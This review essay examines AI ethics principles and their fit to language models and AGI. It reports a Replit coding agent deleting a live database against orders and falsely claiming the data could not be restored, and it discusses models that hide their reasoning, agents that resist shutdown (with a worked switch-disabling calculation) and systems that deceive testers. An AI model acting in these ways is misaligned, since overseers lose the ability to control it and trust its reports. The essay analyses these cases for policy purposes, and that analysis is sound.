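Everyone then read eleven vignettes (short descriptions of a dilemma). For each one, they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. The researchers based most of the dilemmas on programmers' questions in an online forum and on an earlier study of business students.

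The code made no significant difference, even on a vignette that resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 chose to write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

A vignette study presents everyone with the same dilemma, so if the groups answer differently, the ethics code is the likely cause. But it measures what people say they would do, with no job or deadline at stake, and it limits them to options the researchers wrote. A developer at work could ask a colleague, stall, or propose a different solution.

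The experiment's comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the results show only that the code added little to a general appeal to ethics. The groups had only 49 and 56 people, so a single vignette could reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more, and could easily have missed a modest effect.

A follow-up analysis was more encouraging. None of the 19 students who mentioned recognising the Volkswagen story chose to write the software, whereas 12 of the other 44 did. McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of notorious cases may influence them more than a code does. That is possible, but knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, and students who follow such news may already have been more scrupulous.

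Studies of ethics codes outside computing have had mixed results. Several of the earlier experiments McNamara and colleagues list found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and others found no effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, that found merely having a code made no discernible difference. Codes had an effect only where organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

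### Whether principles delay laws or prepare for them

Some critics say AI ethics initiatives, especially industry-sponsored ones, are meant to delay regulation, and Mittelstadt finds this accusation hard to dismiss. By signing a code without enforceable obligations, a company improves its reputation without giving anything up. Signing also gives politicians a reason not to legislate, since the industry appears to be dealing with the problem already.

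The accusation is about both motives and effects. The motive is plausible for some companies, but much less plausible for the campaign groups and trade unions that also wrote principles. The effect is hard to establish because nobody knows which laws would have passed otherwise. The European Union is a counterexample to the strongest version of the accusation, that principles prevent laws. The Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, two years after its expert group published the guidelines, and the Act's preamble refers to them. The guidelines may still have delayed the Act.

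Defenders of principles reply that lawmakers have to start somewhere. A list of principles gives engineers, lawyers and officials common terms, and sorts the problems that later rules must address. Even a vague phrase like "do no harm" leads doctors to argue about what counts as harm when a treatment is painful or a patient asks for help to die, and those arguments produce more precise rules.

The defenders also argue that principles shape a profession's culture, which matters because no rulebook covers every decision and because people follow rules more willingly when they believe in them. For example, the law may require a doctor to obtain a patient's consent before an operation, but a doctor who cares about patients' autonomy will make sure that the patient understands the options rather than just get a signature. By analogy, developers who care about fairness would look for bias that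 a required audit misses.

Defenders who argue this way accept that principles alone would leave room for ethics washing, and they want binding rules as well. They disagree with Mittelstadt about how much principles add to such rules, and about whether AI developers share enough of a culture for principles to shape. Medicine's history partly supports them, because respect for patients' choices became a central norm, but that norm developed alongside legislation. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, and the commission it created then wrote the Belmont Report, the best-known American statement of principles for research on people.

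Khan, Badshah and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of AI*, reviewed 27 studies and identified vague principles and a lack of ethical knowledge as significant obstacles to adopting AI ethics. They also describe case studies in which developers did some of what the principles recommend, such as documenting their work, without applying the principles themselves. This evidence predates ChatGPT and may not describe current practice.

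*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) argues that existing instruments often lack enforceable controls over the whole life of a system. It proposes "gates" at every stage, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. A model would have to meet numerical thresholds for performance and safety, satisfy legal and procedural checks, and stay within limits on carbon emissions and water use. A team could program the gates into its development software to block a model that failed from moving to the next stage.

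This would make principles testable and give them some enforcement within the company. The paper sets out in advance how to evaluate the gates but reports no results yet. A company that sets its own thresholds can also lower them when a product is late, unless someone outside the company has the power to object.

American employers may soon show what happens without such an outsider. Some vendors of hiring software use the four-fifths ratio in their bias audits, and industrial psychologists have professional standards for validating hiring tests that don't depend on the federal guidelines. If companies keep calculating the ratio after the EEOC stops asking for it, that would be some evidence that the norm has taken hold. Private lawsuits and state laws will give many companies a legal reason to continue, so the better evidence would come from companies that face neither.

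## Applying the principles to large language models

If a hiring screen passes 60% of men and 45% of women, an outsider can calculate the disparity. Suppose the employer replaces the screen with an office assistant based on a large language model. A developer trains the model. A software firm, the integrator, adds instructions and a link to the employer's files and sells the result. Recruiters use the assistant to rank applicants, draft rejection letters, summarise interviews and look up employment law.

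### What a language model lacks

The developer of a language model does not have the single purpose, known group of applicants, yes-or-no output or responsible employer that the hiring screen had.

Because people can use a large language model in so many ways, there is no single measure of a correct answer. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, point out that companies don't mainly sell such models as substitutes for narrow systems. The developer also can't know during training whom the model will affect. Those affected may include job applicants, readers of its answers, and people who run the websites it learned from.

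A large language model's output is free text or, if the integrator connects the model to other software, an action. An auditor can count rejected applicants, but text is harder to check because a rejection letter can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead the applicant about the reason. An assistant with access to email may send that letter before anyone has read it.

Responsibility is also divided among the developer, the integrator and the employer. The developer knows how it trained the model but may not know that anyone uses it to rank job applicants. The integrator knows what instructions it added, and only the employer knows the applicants.

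Some tests that don't work for a large language model in general still work for a particular use of it. When recruiters use a model to rank applicants, for example, the task has a purpose and affects a known group, whatever software does it.

### Fairness

A principle of fairness requires that people do not lose out because of the group they belong to. The simplest test for a narrow system is whether it receives information about the group, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. Goldman Sachs relied on this idea when couples noticed that its Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands, and it answered that it did not base decisions on factors like gender.

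Other tests compare outcomes. Demographic parity means groups pass at equal rates. The COMPAS dispute was about two others, equalized odds (equal error rates across groups) and calibration (scores that are equally reliable for each group).

Anthis and colleagues argue that none of these tests can establish that a general-purpose model is fair. Unawareness fails because text has no separate field for gender or nationality that a developer could delete. In their example sentence, Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" would also remove the clue that she went to Brazil. Language models can also guess a writer's age, location and gender from text that never states them.

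Comparing outcomes fails because there are too many to compare. With 50 uses, 20 languages and 10 groups, an auditor would have 10,000 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 500 of them would look unfair by chance even if the model treated every group alike.

Systems that are fair on their own can also become unfair when developers combine them. Two hiring screens might each pass half of the men and half of the women. If both pass the same men but choose women independently of each other, an employer who requires applicants to pass both will interview 50% of the men and 25% of the women. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 1 for each screen but 0.5 for the two together. An AI office assistant may combine several models from different companies in this way.

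Developers instead mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. One benchmark, BBQ, checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. Anthis and colleagues accept that such benchmarks capture something important, but a model that passes can still treat people unfairly in actual use.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) measured how large this gap can be in hiring. Earlier studies had suggested that an instruction to avoid bias was enough to remove it. Karvonen and Marks added realistic details to the prompts, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. A developer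 who had tested the same models with only the simpler prompts would have reported no problem.

The best available substitute is therefore to test each important use separately, as Anthis and colleagues also recommend. The "impossibility" in their title refers to fairness across every use at once, a claim they support with argument rather than measurements. An employer can still calculate the ratio of pass rates between groups of its own applicants. But the developer, who has the most power to change the model, can't do this for employers it doesn't know about.

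Language models also create a fairness problem for the people whose writing they are trained on. A search engine can treat websites fairly by giving similar sites similar exposure. If someone asks a chatbot how to roast coffee beans and never visits a website, all coffee sites get equal exposure only because none of them gets any.

### Transparency

Transparency principles usually call for telling people when they are dealing with AI and giving those affected an explanation. For a simple hiring screen, a developer can list the factors and their weights. If the screen is more complex, a tester can still change one word in a CV and see whether the score changes.

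The tester can do the same with a language model, and the result is useful for that CV and that prompt. But the method does not explain how the model reached its answer. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Ferdaus, Abdelguerfi and colleagues, 2024) reviews several ways of finding out. Some researchers look at which words in a text the model gives most weight to, though others dispute that these weights explain its answers. Some fit a simpler model that imitates the complicated one. Others trace small circuits inside the network, which gives more detail but takes a lot of work.

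Users can also ask the model for its reasons, and many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether that text is reliable. They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Karvonen and Marks similarly found that the written reasoning gave no sign of the bias in hiring decisions. A rejected applicant might therefore receive a plausible explanation that leaves out the real cause.

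In practice, companies mostly publish documents about the model that cover its intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. These help an integrator choose a model, but an applicant can't use them to find out why the employer rejected her. They also omit a lot. Anthis and colleagues write that no leading model has training data documented well enough for outsiders to check, and that this includes Llama, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of historical soldiers and politicians who had almost all been white men. People outside the company could see the error but had little information about how the system produced the images.

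### Privacy

Under a privacy principle, organisations should control who can access personal data and use it only for legitimate purposes. An auditor of a hiring screen can list the fields in its database, check who opened them and delete a person's record on request.

A language model's training data may contain personal information anywhere in billions of pages, and the model may reproduce some of it. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) separates this risk from the risk that a model correctly infers something private. If a model infers from a person's harmless posts that she is ill, there may be no record of her illness to delete.

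Developers try to remove personal details from the training text or replace the text with synthetic text. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single person's data has much influence on the model. Testers also prompt finished models to try to extract personal details. These methods mainly address leaks and do little to prevent inference, because the ability to draw conclusions from text is a large part of what customers pay for.

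Researchers disagree about how serious the leaks are. Hagendorff (2024), in *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, objects that many papers repeat the claim about leaks despite evidence that models were bad at connecting personal information with the right individual. He treats that connection as necessary for a privacy violation. This is a fair criticism of the papers, but it depended on how capable models were at the time and doesn't address the worry about inference.

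### Accountability

Someone should be accountable for an AI system's results and correct them when they are wrong. With the original screen, an applicant could complain to the employer, and the employer could take the complaint to the vendor under their contract.

A case from July 2025 shows why this is harder with a language model. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out Replit's coding agent, a model that carries out tasks with other software. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database. The agent also wrongly reported that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones.

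Replit accepted the blame here, but each party could have blamed another. The developer of the underlying model could say that it did not decide to give the agent access to a database. The integrator could say that it did not train the model to ignore instructions, and both could argue that the user should have kept a backup. Catapang adds that faults from early stages, such as a biased selection of data, tend to persist and grow through later ones. A company at the end of the chain may therefore be held responsible for a fault it cannot detect or fix.

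In place of clear accountability, organisations usually rely on contracts, terms of use and logs of what the system did. Ferdaus and colleagues recommend that they also set up ethics committees, document how their models perform and give users a way to complain. These measures help people reconstruct what happened, but they don't determine who pays. Hagendorff found that accountability was less prominent in writing on generative AI than in older guidelines, and that papers often mentioned it without saying what it involved. Legislators have since begun to settle part of the question of who is accountable by giving developers of large models specific duties.

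### Safety

A safe system works reliably and doesn't cause unreasonable harm. Developers test a narrow system by measuring its error rate on data held back from training and checking that the same input produces the same output.

A language model can fail both checks and still be useful. It usually picks each next word partly at random, so the same question may get different answers. A low error rate on exam questions is also weak evidence of how the model will behave when a user asks for something testers did not anticipate, or deliberately tries to get round its restrictions ("jailbreaking").

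Developers hire people to attack their models before release, a practice called red teaming. They also measure whether a model can help with dangerous tasks, train it to refuse some requests and monitor its use after release. Red teaming is better at finding faults than at showing that none remain. If testers make 1,000 attempts and none succeeds, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 100 million conversations a day, that would mean up to 300,000 failures a day. This estimate assumes that the attempts resemble real conversations, but attackers look for unusual wording that works.

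*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) proposes a more systematic way to examine a particular use. For each risk, a team fills in a card stating who could be harmed, what kind of harm they could suffer and what has to happen first, such as someone reading the text or acting on it. One card, about content that is often illegal, lists psychological harm to readers, social harm to outside groups and legal harm to the publisher. The cards restore two things a narrow system had from the start, a definite use and a known group of people. They don't specify how much risk is acceptable.

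### Harms that the early texts scarcely named

Researchers described most of the new harms before ChatGPT was released. Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, wrote their report between autumn 2020 and summer 2021. It lists 21 risks in six areas and marks each as "observed" or "anticipated". Besides familiar subjects such as stereotypes, it covers false medical and legal advice, cheap disinformation, code for cyberattacks or weapons, and users who trust a chatbot too much because it seems human.

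*The AI risk repository* (2024), which collects risks from many other documents, used a later version of Weidinger and colleagues' list as the starting point for its own classification. Weidinger and colleagues warned that their original list was a snapshot, and they deliberately left out risks that depended on capabilities several years away and risks from models that combine language with vision or robotics.

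Hagendorff's review shows how far the subject had grown by early 2024. He started with 1,674 search results for work published since 2021 and ended up with 179 documents. Coding them paragraph by paragraph, he found 378 ethical issues, which he grouped into 19 topics. Fairness was by far the most common topic, followed by safety, harmful content and "hallucinations", meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. He also found subjects that earlier reviews of guidelines had not, including jailbreaking, copyright and effects on human creativity. He reviewed academic papers this time, so the results show researchers' concerns rather than any framework's requirements.

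Five harms stand out because the early principles fit them so loosely.

**Fabricated statements.** Early frameworks called for accuracy, but a model can score higher on accuracy while making up more false statements. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on short factual questions. The older model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer one answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by correct answers alone would put the older model first, though it was wrong almost three times as often.

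*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Additional training for persuasiveness made the models up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so developers can't assume that market pressure for a convincing model will also produce a truthful one.

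**Help with cyberattacks and weapons.** A narrow hiring tool can't write malicious code, so its developers have no reason to test for it. Hagendorff traced the claim that language models help people make pathogens back through its citations and found only a handful of experiments, which did not show that the models were more useful than a search engine. He also doubted the evidence on cyberattacks. Models have since become far more capable, especially at hacking, so his conclusions no longer apply to current models.

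*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and socialised less with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have used it more. The principle of autonomy is relevant, but it mostly concerns people losing decisions to a machine, and these users chose to keep talking.

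The deletion of Lemkin's database is an example of an unauthorised action by an agent. Hagendorff found that the literature rarely considered agents, although they were already in development. A requirement that a person can overrule a score is little help once an agent has acted.

### The OECD revision of 2024

Generative AI led to the revision of one major framework, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which was the first set of AI principles agreed between governments. The OECD has 38 mostly wealthy member countries, and several other countries have adopted the text. OECD members changed the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the principles on 3 May 2024. The table compares the 2019 wording with the current text.

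| Clause | 2019 | Since the revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people define | Can also produce "content"; its objectives may be explicit or implicit |
| 1.1 Growth and well-being | Mentions protecting natural environments | Also mentions environmental sustainability |
| 1.2 Rights and values | Safeguards such as "capacity for human determination" | Safeguards such as human oversight, including against misuse and use outside the intended purpose; misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies |
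| 1.3 Transparency | People whom a system harms can challenge the outcome with plain information about its factors and logic | Adds capabilities and limitations; plain information on data, factors or logic for everyone affected, "where feasible and useful" |
| 1.4 Safety | Systems work safely under normal conditions and under "foreseeable use or misuse" | Adds ways to override, repair or decommission systems, and to strengthen information integrity |
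| 1.5 Accountability | Those who develop or use AI answer for its proper functioning | Takes over traceability and risk management from 1.4; adds cooperation with suppliers and users, and risks to labour and intellectual property rights |

The clause on overriding, repairing and decommissioning systems is the most important addition. OECD (2024), a report to ministers on the first five years of the Recommendation, links it to discussions at a summit held by the British government in November 2023 about humans losing control of AI. The clause applies when a system risks "undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour", but it defines neither term. It calls for mechanisms to be in place "as appropriate" without naming anyone who has to provide them. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall copies of weights it has published, and the clause gives no guidance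 on whether to publish them.

The change on misuse is smaller than it looks, because systems were already expected to withstand foreseeable misuse under the 2019 text. The new wording also calls for safeguards from developers and users, including for uses outside a system's intended purpose. This works for a hiring screen, which has a narrow purpose, but if a language model's developer declares that its purpose is to help with any lawful task, very little apart from crime falls outside it.

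The OECD uses "information integrity" to mean, broadly, that people can still find accurate information from a variety of sources. In this clause, it calls for mechanisms to support information integrity "where technically feasible" and with respect for freedom of expression. It does not specify whether these mechanisms should label generated images, correct false answers or do something else. Information integrity and freedom of expression can also conflict when a user asks for help with a one-sided political leaflet.

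On explanations, the revision calls for more people to receive information, and about more things, but it also adds the words "where feasible and useful". Since nobody can yet reliably explain a language model's answer, a company could argue that this exception covers most of what its model does.

The text remains general and non-binding. It contains no thresholds or tests, and it divides responsibility only by saying that people should act according to their roles. The next report on how well it works is due within five years of the revision, so it may not appear until 2029.

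### Whether general principles are enough

Defenders of the older principles can answer that they were meant to be general. Fairness to a job applicant doesn't depend on whether a spreadsheet, a hiring screen or a language model rejected her. The old principles also cover the new harms: fabrication falls under truthfulness, dependence under autonomy, and runaway agents under human control. A text about particular techniques would have been out of date within a few years, as the paper by Weidinger and colleagues partly was.

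The OECD's own review supports this view. It found the 2019 Recommendation "fit for purpose overall" and reported that the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty had adopted the updated definition. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post on the revision, adds that non-binding principles let countries with different legal systems move at their own pace. The OECD is not a neutral judge of its own principles, but governments did copy the definition into binding law.

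Ordinary law can also cover chatbots without special rules. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and applied the general rule that a business must take reasonable care over what it tells customers.

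But in the Air Canada case, the customer had a right to bring a claim, earlier cases had established what reasonable care means, and the tribunal could order payment. An ethics principle such as truthfulness comes with none of these, and a principle of autonomy could support both sides of an argument over a companion app, much as fairness did in the hiring case.

*Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (Yi, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from the existing guidelines. It finds many of the values too broad to guide a developer and, like Hagendorff, notes a preference for problems with known technical solutions. Principles also conflict, since publishing everything about a model would make it more transparent but easier to attack. The paper calls for researchers, companies and regulators to agree on a single framework, but another list of principles would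 have the same weakness unless it also settled such conflicts.

Numerical tests are also only a partial answer. Catapang's proposed checkpoints for language models use established fairness measures, including demographic parity and equalized odds, which Anthis and colleagues consider unworkable for a model with no fixed use. A team would have to choose a use and a group of people before it could set a threshold.

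Defenders of the principles are therefore right that they apply to language models, and the OECD has made clear that its own do. An employer who uses a model for a specific task such as hiring can also test it for fairness with methods that predate ChatGPT. The principles are hardest to turn into tests for developers of general models, and for harms such as persuasion and dependence, where researchers can measure an effect but there is no agreed limit on how much is acceptable.

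## What the frameworks say about artificial general intelligence

No AGI existed to test when most of the frameworks appeared, so a framework that covers AGI has to deal with preparation: what developers research, what they plan for and when they hold back. Most early frameworks omit AGI. The main exceptions are a chapter that the IEEE published in December 2016, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), OpenAI's 2018 charter and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019). The EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence also discussed AGI in its December 2018 draft but shortened the passage in the final text.

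### Who has to do what

| Text | Who has to act | What they have to do | When | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE chapter, 2016 | Research teams and their institutions | Build systems that accept shutdown; set up review boards | From the start of a project, with extra reviews after events chosen in advance | A board that the developer sets up |
| Asilomar clause 22, 2017 | Nobody named | Apply "strict safety and control measures" to systems that improve or copy themselves | When this could make them rapidly better or more numerous | Nobody named |
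| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | OpenAI | Stop competing with a safety-conscious project and help it | When that project will probably succeed within two years | OpenAI |
| EU draft, December 2018 | Nobody named | Keep long-term risks in view and invest in understanding them | No date | Nobody named |
| EU final text, April 2019 | Nobody named | Assess long-term concerns | Regularly | Nobody named |
| Beijing principles, May 2019 | Nobody named | Encourage research on the risks | Continuously | Nobody named |

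Only the IEEE chapter is detailed enough for an engineer to work from. The chapter argues that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, and that developers may not be able to add safety later. It compares this with the programming language C, whose designers chose a memory-saving way to mark the end of a piece of text. Decades later, that choice still left programs written in C open to a common type of attack.

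The chapter therefore recommends systems that are "safe by design", meaning they would be safe even without the restrictions around them. A system does not meet this standard if it has strong incentives to manipulate its operators and fails to do so only because developers have limited its actions.

The IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* also recommends that review boards of impartial experts follow each project from the beginning. It recommends settling in advance which events would trigger a special review, such as a system far exceeding expectations, rapidly improving itself or resisting correction. It also says researchers who think their laboratory is neglecting safety should be able to tell the wider field without retaliation. But the chapter doesn't give the boards any power to stop a project.

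The summary of the second version of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, from December 2017, listed "alleged" AGI among future technology concerns and warned that some AGI designs probably can't be aligned with human interests. The 2019 edition left out the chapters on AGI and autonomous weapons "for timing reasons", but said they might appear later.

The last five of the 23 Asilomar principles concern "longer-term issues". They call on people to avoid strong assumptions about how capable AI can become, plan for advanced AI with care that matches its importance, and reduce catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact. Principle 22 requires "strict" safety and control measures for self-improving systems. Someone could observe when the principle applies, but "strict" could mean almost anything. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*,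 a critique of the principles, points out that without such transparency the public has to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and interpret them reasonably.

Clause 23 requires superintelligence to benefit all humanity and serve "widely shared ethical ideals". The wording comes almost unchanged from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the IEEE chapter also quotes. The exceptions are therefore not independent, and were written largely by people who had read the same few authors.

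The lead drafter named in *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) is Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had co-written the 2018 survey that found AGI missing from most sets of principles. Its two sentences on the subject encourage research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence and call for "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019) preferred it to the OECD's principles partly because it acknowledged these risks, but found no concrete steps for putting the principles into practice.

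### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter contains the most precise commitment. The company was concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

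This commitment specifies an actor, an action and a time, but OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold. The charter has no procedure for settling a disagreement if, for example, a rival puts its own chance of building AGI within two years at 60% and OpenAI puts the rival's chance at 30%. OpenAI also judges whether the rival has the right values, even though a favorable judgment would require OpenAI to give up its own project.

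OpenAI cited the clause again in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, as one of the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. The clause is missing from the five principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which Altman published on 26 April as the company's chief executive. Altman instead expects "periods" when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious problems before it proceeds. This covers more than the old clause, since it includes problems for society and could mean a pause in OpenAI's own work. But it doesn't specify what would trigger such a period, and it doesn't oblige OpenAI to help a competitor.

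It is unclear whether OpenAI's charter commitment to step aside still applies. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reported that OpenAI had decided to no longer step aside, but the charter was still on the company's website in June 2026. In a policy agenda from the same month, however, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as its guide. Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but his text does not mention the old commitment.

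### Two versions of the European text

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence disagreed about AGI. It described its draft passage on longer-term concerns as "highly controversial" within the group and asked the public for views. The passage states that all AI at the time was built for particular domains and that long-term concerns were speculative. It adds that their probability might be very low, but the harm could be very high.

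The draft gives three examples: conscious machines, machines that make and act on their own moral judgements, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. A footnote explains that even if designers carefully built human values into a self-improving system, nobody could be sure that those values would survive as it produced more powerful successors. The group concluded that people should keep these possibilities in mind and invest in reducing the uncertainty.

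The final text refers to long-term concerns that one can "hypothesize" rather than "identify". It mentions AGI only in a footnote, which adds that many people consider such things unrealistic. It drops the explanation of how a self-improving system could lose its values, and it replaces the advice to invest with advice to carry out regular assessments. This is an improvement in one respect, because regular assessments would pick up changes in the technology. But the group didn't assign the task to anyone, and its own mandate ended in July 2020.

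Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, described some of the drafting process in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, including systems that people could no longer understand or control. He said members from industry insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The December draft already uses the milder heading "critical concerns", so the group had softened at least some of the wording before it published anything.

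### Why the usual principles fit badly

Even if a framework discussed AGI at length, its other principles would be hard to apply to AGI. With software that screens job applicants, people control the system, harm comes from its use, the injured person can complain, and regulators can learn from mistakes, but none of these conditions is certain to hold for AGI.

On human oversight, the European assessment list asks whether a team has a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely. That is a sensible question about a hiring screen, which can't interfere with the button, but a stop button may not be enough for a more capable system. The IEEE chapter cites an argument by Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that sufficiently capable systems would by default try to stay switched on and gather resources, because both are useful for almost any goal.

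For example, suppose a system gets 10 points for finishing a task, and there is a 30% chance that its operators will switch it off first. Its expected score is 7 points, or 10 if it disables the switch. If its designers also awarded 10 points for being switched off, the system would gain nothing by disabling the switch, but it would have no reason to keep the switch working either. If they awarded 12 points, the system would do best by provoking its operators into switching it off.

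The calculation applies to a system that plans its actions to maximise a score, and researchers disagree about how closely trained models resemble such a system. A principle of oversight doesn't help settle that disagreement, because it assumes that the controls work. The European draft reasonably calls for more extensive testing and stricter governance as a system's autonomy increases, but it doesn't specify at what point a system would be too autonomous for any test to be sufficient.

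Frameworks also tend to focus on products with users. They ask companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, explain decisions to them and let them appeal, all of which happens after release. A company that built AGI might test it or use it for its own research for months before release. During that time, a system with access to the company's computers could cause damage, or someone could steal it. The IEEE framework accounts for this by asking for secure test environments and for reviews from the start of a project.

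It is also unclear who could complain. A rejected applicant can sue because she lost something the law protects. If a company exposes everybody to a 1% chance of disaster, nobody has an injury to sue over until the disaster happens, and by then there may be no court to hear the case. A gradual loss of democratic control would similarly affect everyone a little without giving any individual grounds to sue.

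OpenAI declares in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Unlike a doctor's patient, humanity can't sue if OpenAI breaches that duty. American state attorneys general can partly fill this gap because they can hold a charity to its stated purpose. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used this power to obtain conditions on OpenAI's restructuring. None of the AGI clauses provides for that much enforcement.

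Medicine got many of its rules by learning from accidents, and Altman describes OpenAI's approach in similar terms. OpenAI was nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and he now considers that worry misplaced. The company developed "iterative deployment" from this experience, releasing systems in stages and correcting course. This approach works well when mistakes are frequent, small and reversible.

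Releasing systems in stages works much less well for rare disasters. If a technology has a 1% chance each year of causing an irreversible catastrophe, there is an 82% chance that 20 years will pass without one, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the technology is safe. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40%. Staged release can still give useful warning if large failures resemble small ones. For example, a model that deceives its testers about something trivial gives its developer a reason to stop. But a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise would give no such warning, and nobody knows which pattern is more likely.

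### Whether the frameworks were right to leave AGI out

The practical argument for leaving AGI out is that committees and readers have limited time and patience. In 2018, people were already losing jobs, loans and liberty because of faulty software, while AGI was, in Hagendorff's words, "purely speculative". Talk of future superintelligence can also benefit companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and draws attention away from what those products do now.

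Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two Princeton computer scientists, give a more developed version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly, because businesses take decades to reorganise around a new technology and are most cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They think this leaves time to adapt, and that people can keep control through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access, which companies have commercial reasons to use.

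They call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether its true probability is zero but further research could settle the question. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they consider. They recommend research to reduce the uncertainty and measures that make society more resilient whatever happens. They oppose drastic steps such as restricting advanced AI to a few developers, which could concentrate power and leave fewer people able to defend against misuse.

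The main argument for acting early is that developers may be unable to add safety to a finished system, as the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* warns. In that case, a framework that waits for AGI to exist would be too late to affect its design. Rulemaking is slow, since the EU adopted its AI Act five years after its ethics guidelines. Companies racing to build AGI also have little reason to slow down on their own.

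This argument holds even if the probability is low. In a Future of Life Institute article on the Asilomar clause about risks, one researcher says that even a small chance of a very high consequence deserves serious attention, though only from part of the research community. But the clause ties precautions to expected impact, which depends on a probability nobody can measure. With eight billion people alive, a one in 10,000 chance of human extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, while a one in 10 million chance amounts to 800. The first figure would justify a large international effort and the second very little, and no experiment can currently show which is closer to the truth. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on such estimates.

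Much therefore depends on how burdensome a precaution would be if AGI never arrives. Research on shutdown, a review board and protection for whistleblowers impose little burden, and they are useful for ordinary systems too. A ban would impose a heavy one. In a 2025 statement with more than 100,000 signatures, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Someone who rejects that proposal as premature can still think that the 2019 guidelines should have included the less burdensome measures. Their omission is hard to defend, since the guidelines did include general statements on the common good.

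Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) try to dissolve the dispute in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, arguing that the usual division between near-term and long-term concerns mixes up four distinctions: whether a concern is about current or much more advanced systems, whether its effects come soon or much later, whether those effects are well understood or uncertain, and whether they are extreme or of any size. Mass surveillance, for example, uses existing technology but could entrench a government for generations, so calling it either "near-term" or "long-term" would obscure one of these facts.

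In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that people cooperate without agreeing on the underlying question. They borrow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. For example, someone worried about biased hiring and someone worried about runaway AGI could both support independent audits. In the Future of Life Institute article, the computer scientist Anca Dragan gives a technical reason for optimism. She worries about systems that behave in unwanted ways because people are bad at specifying objectives. This problem already exists and would matter more in a more capable system.

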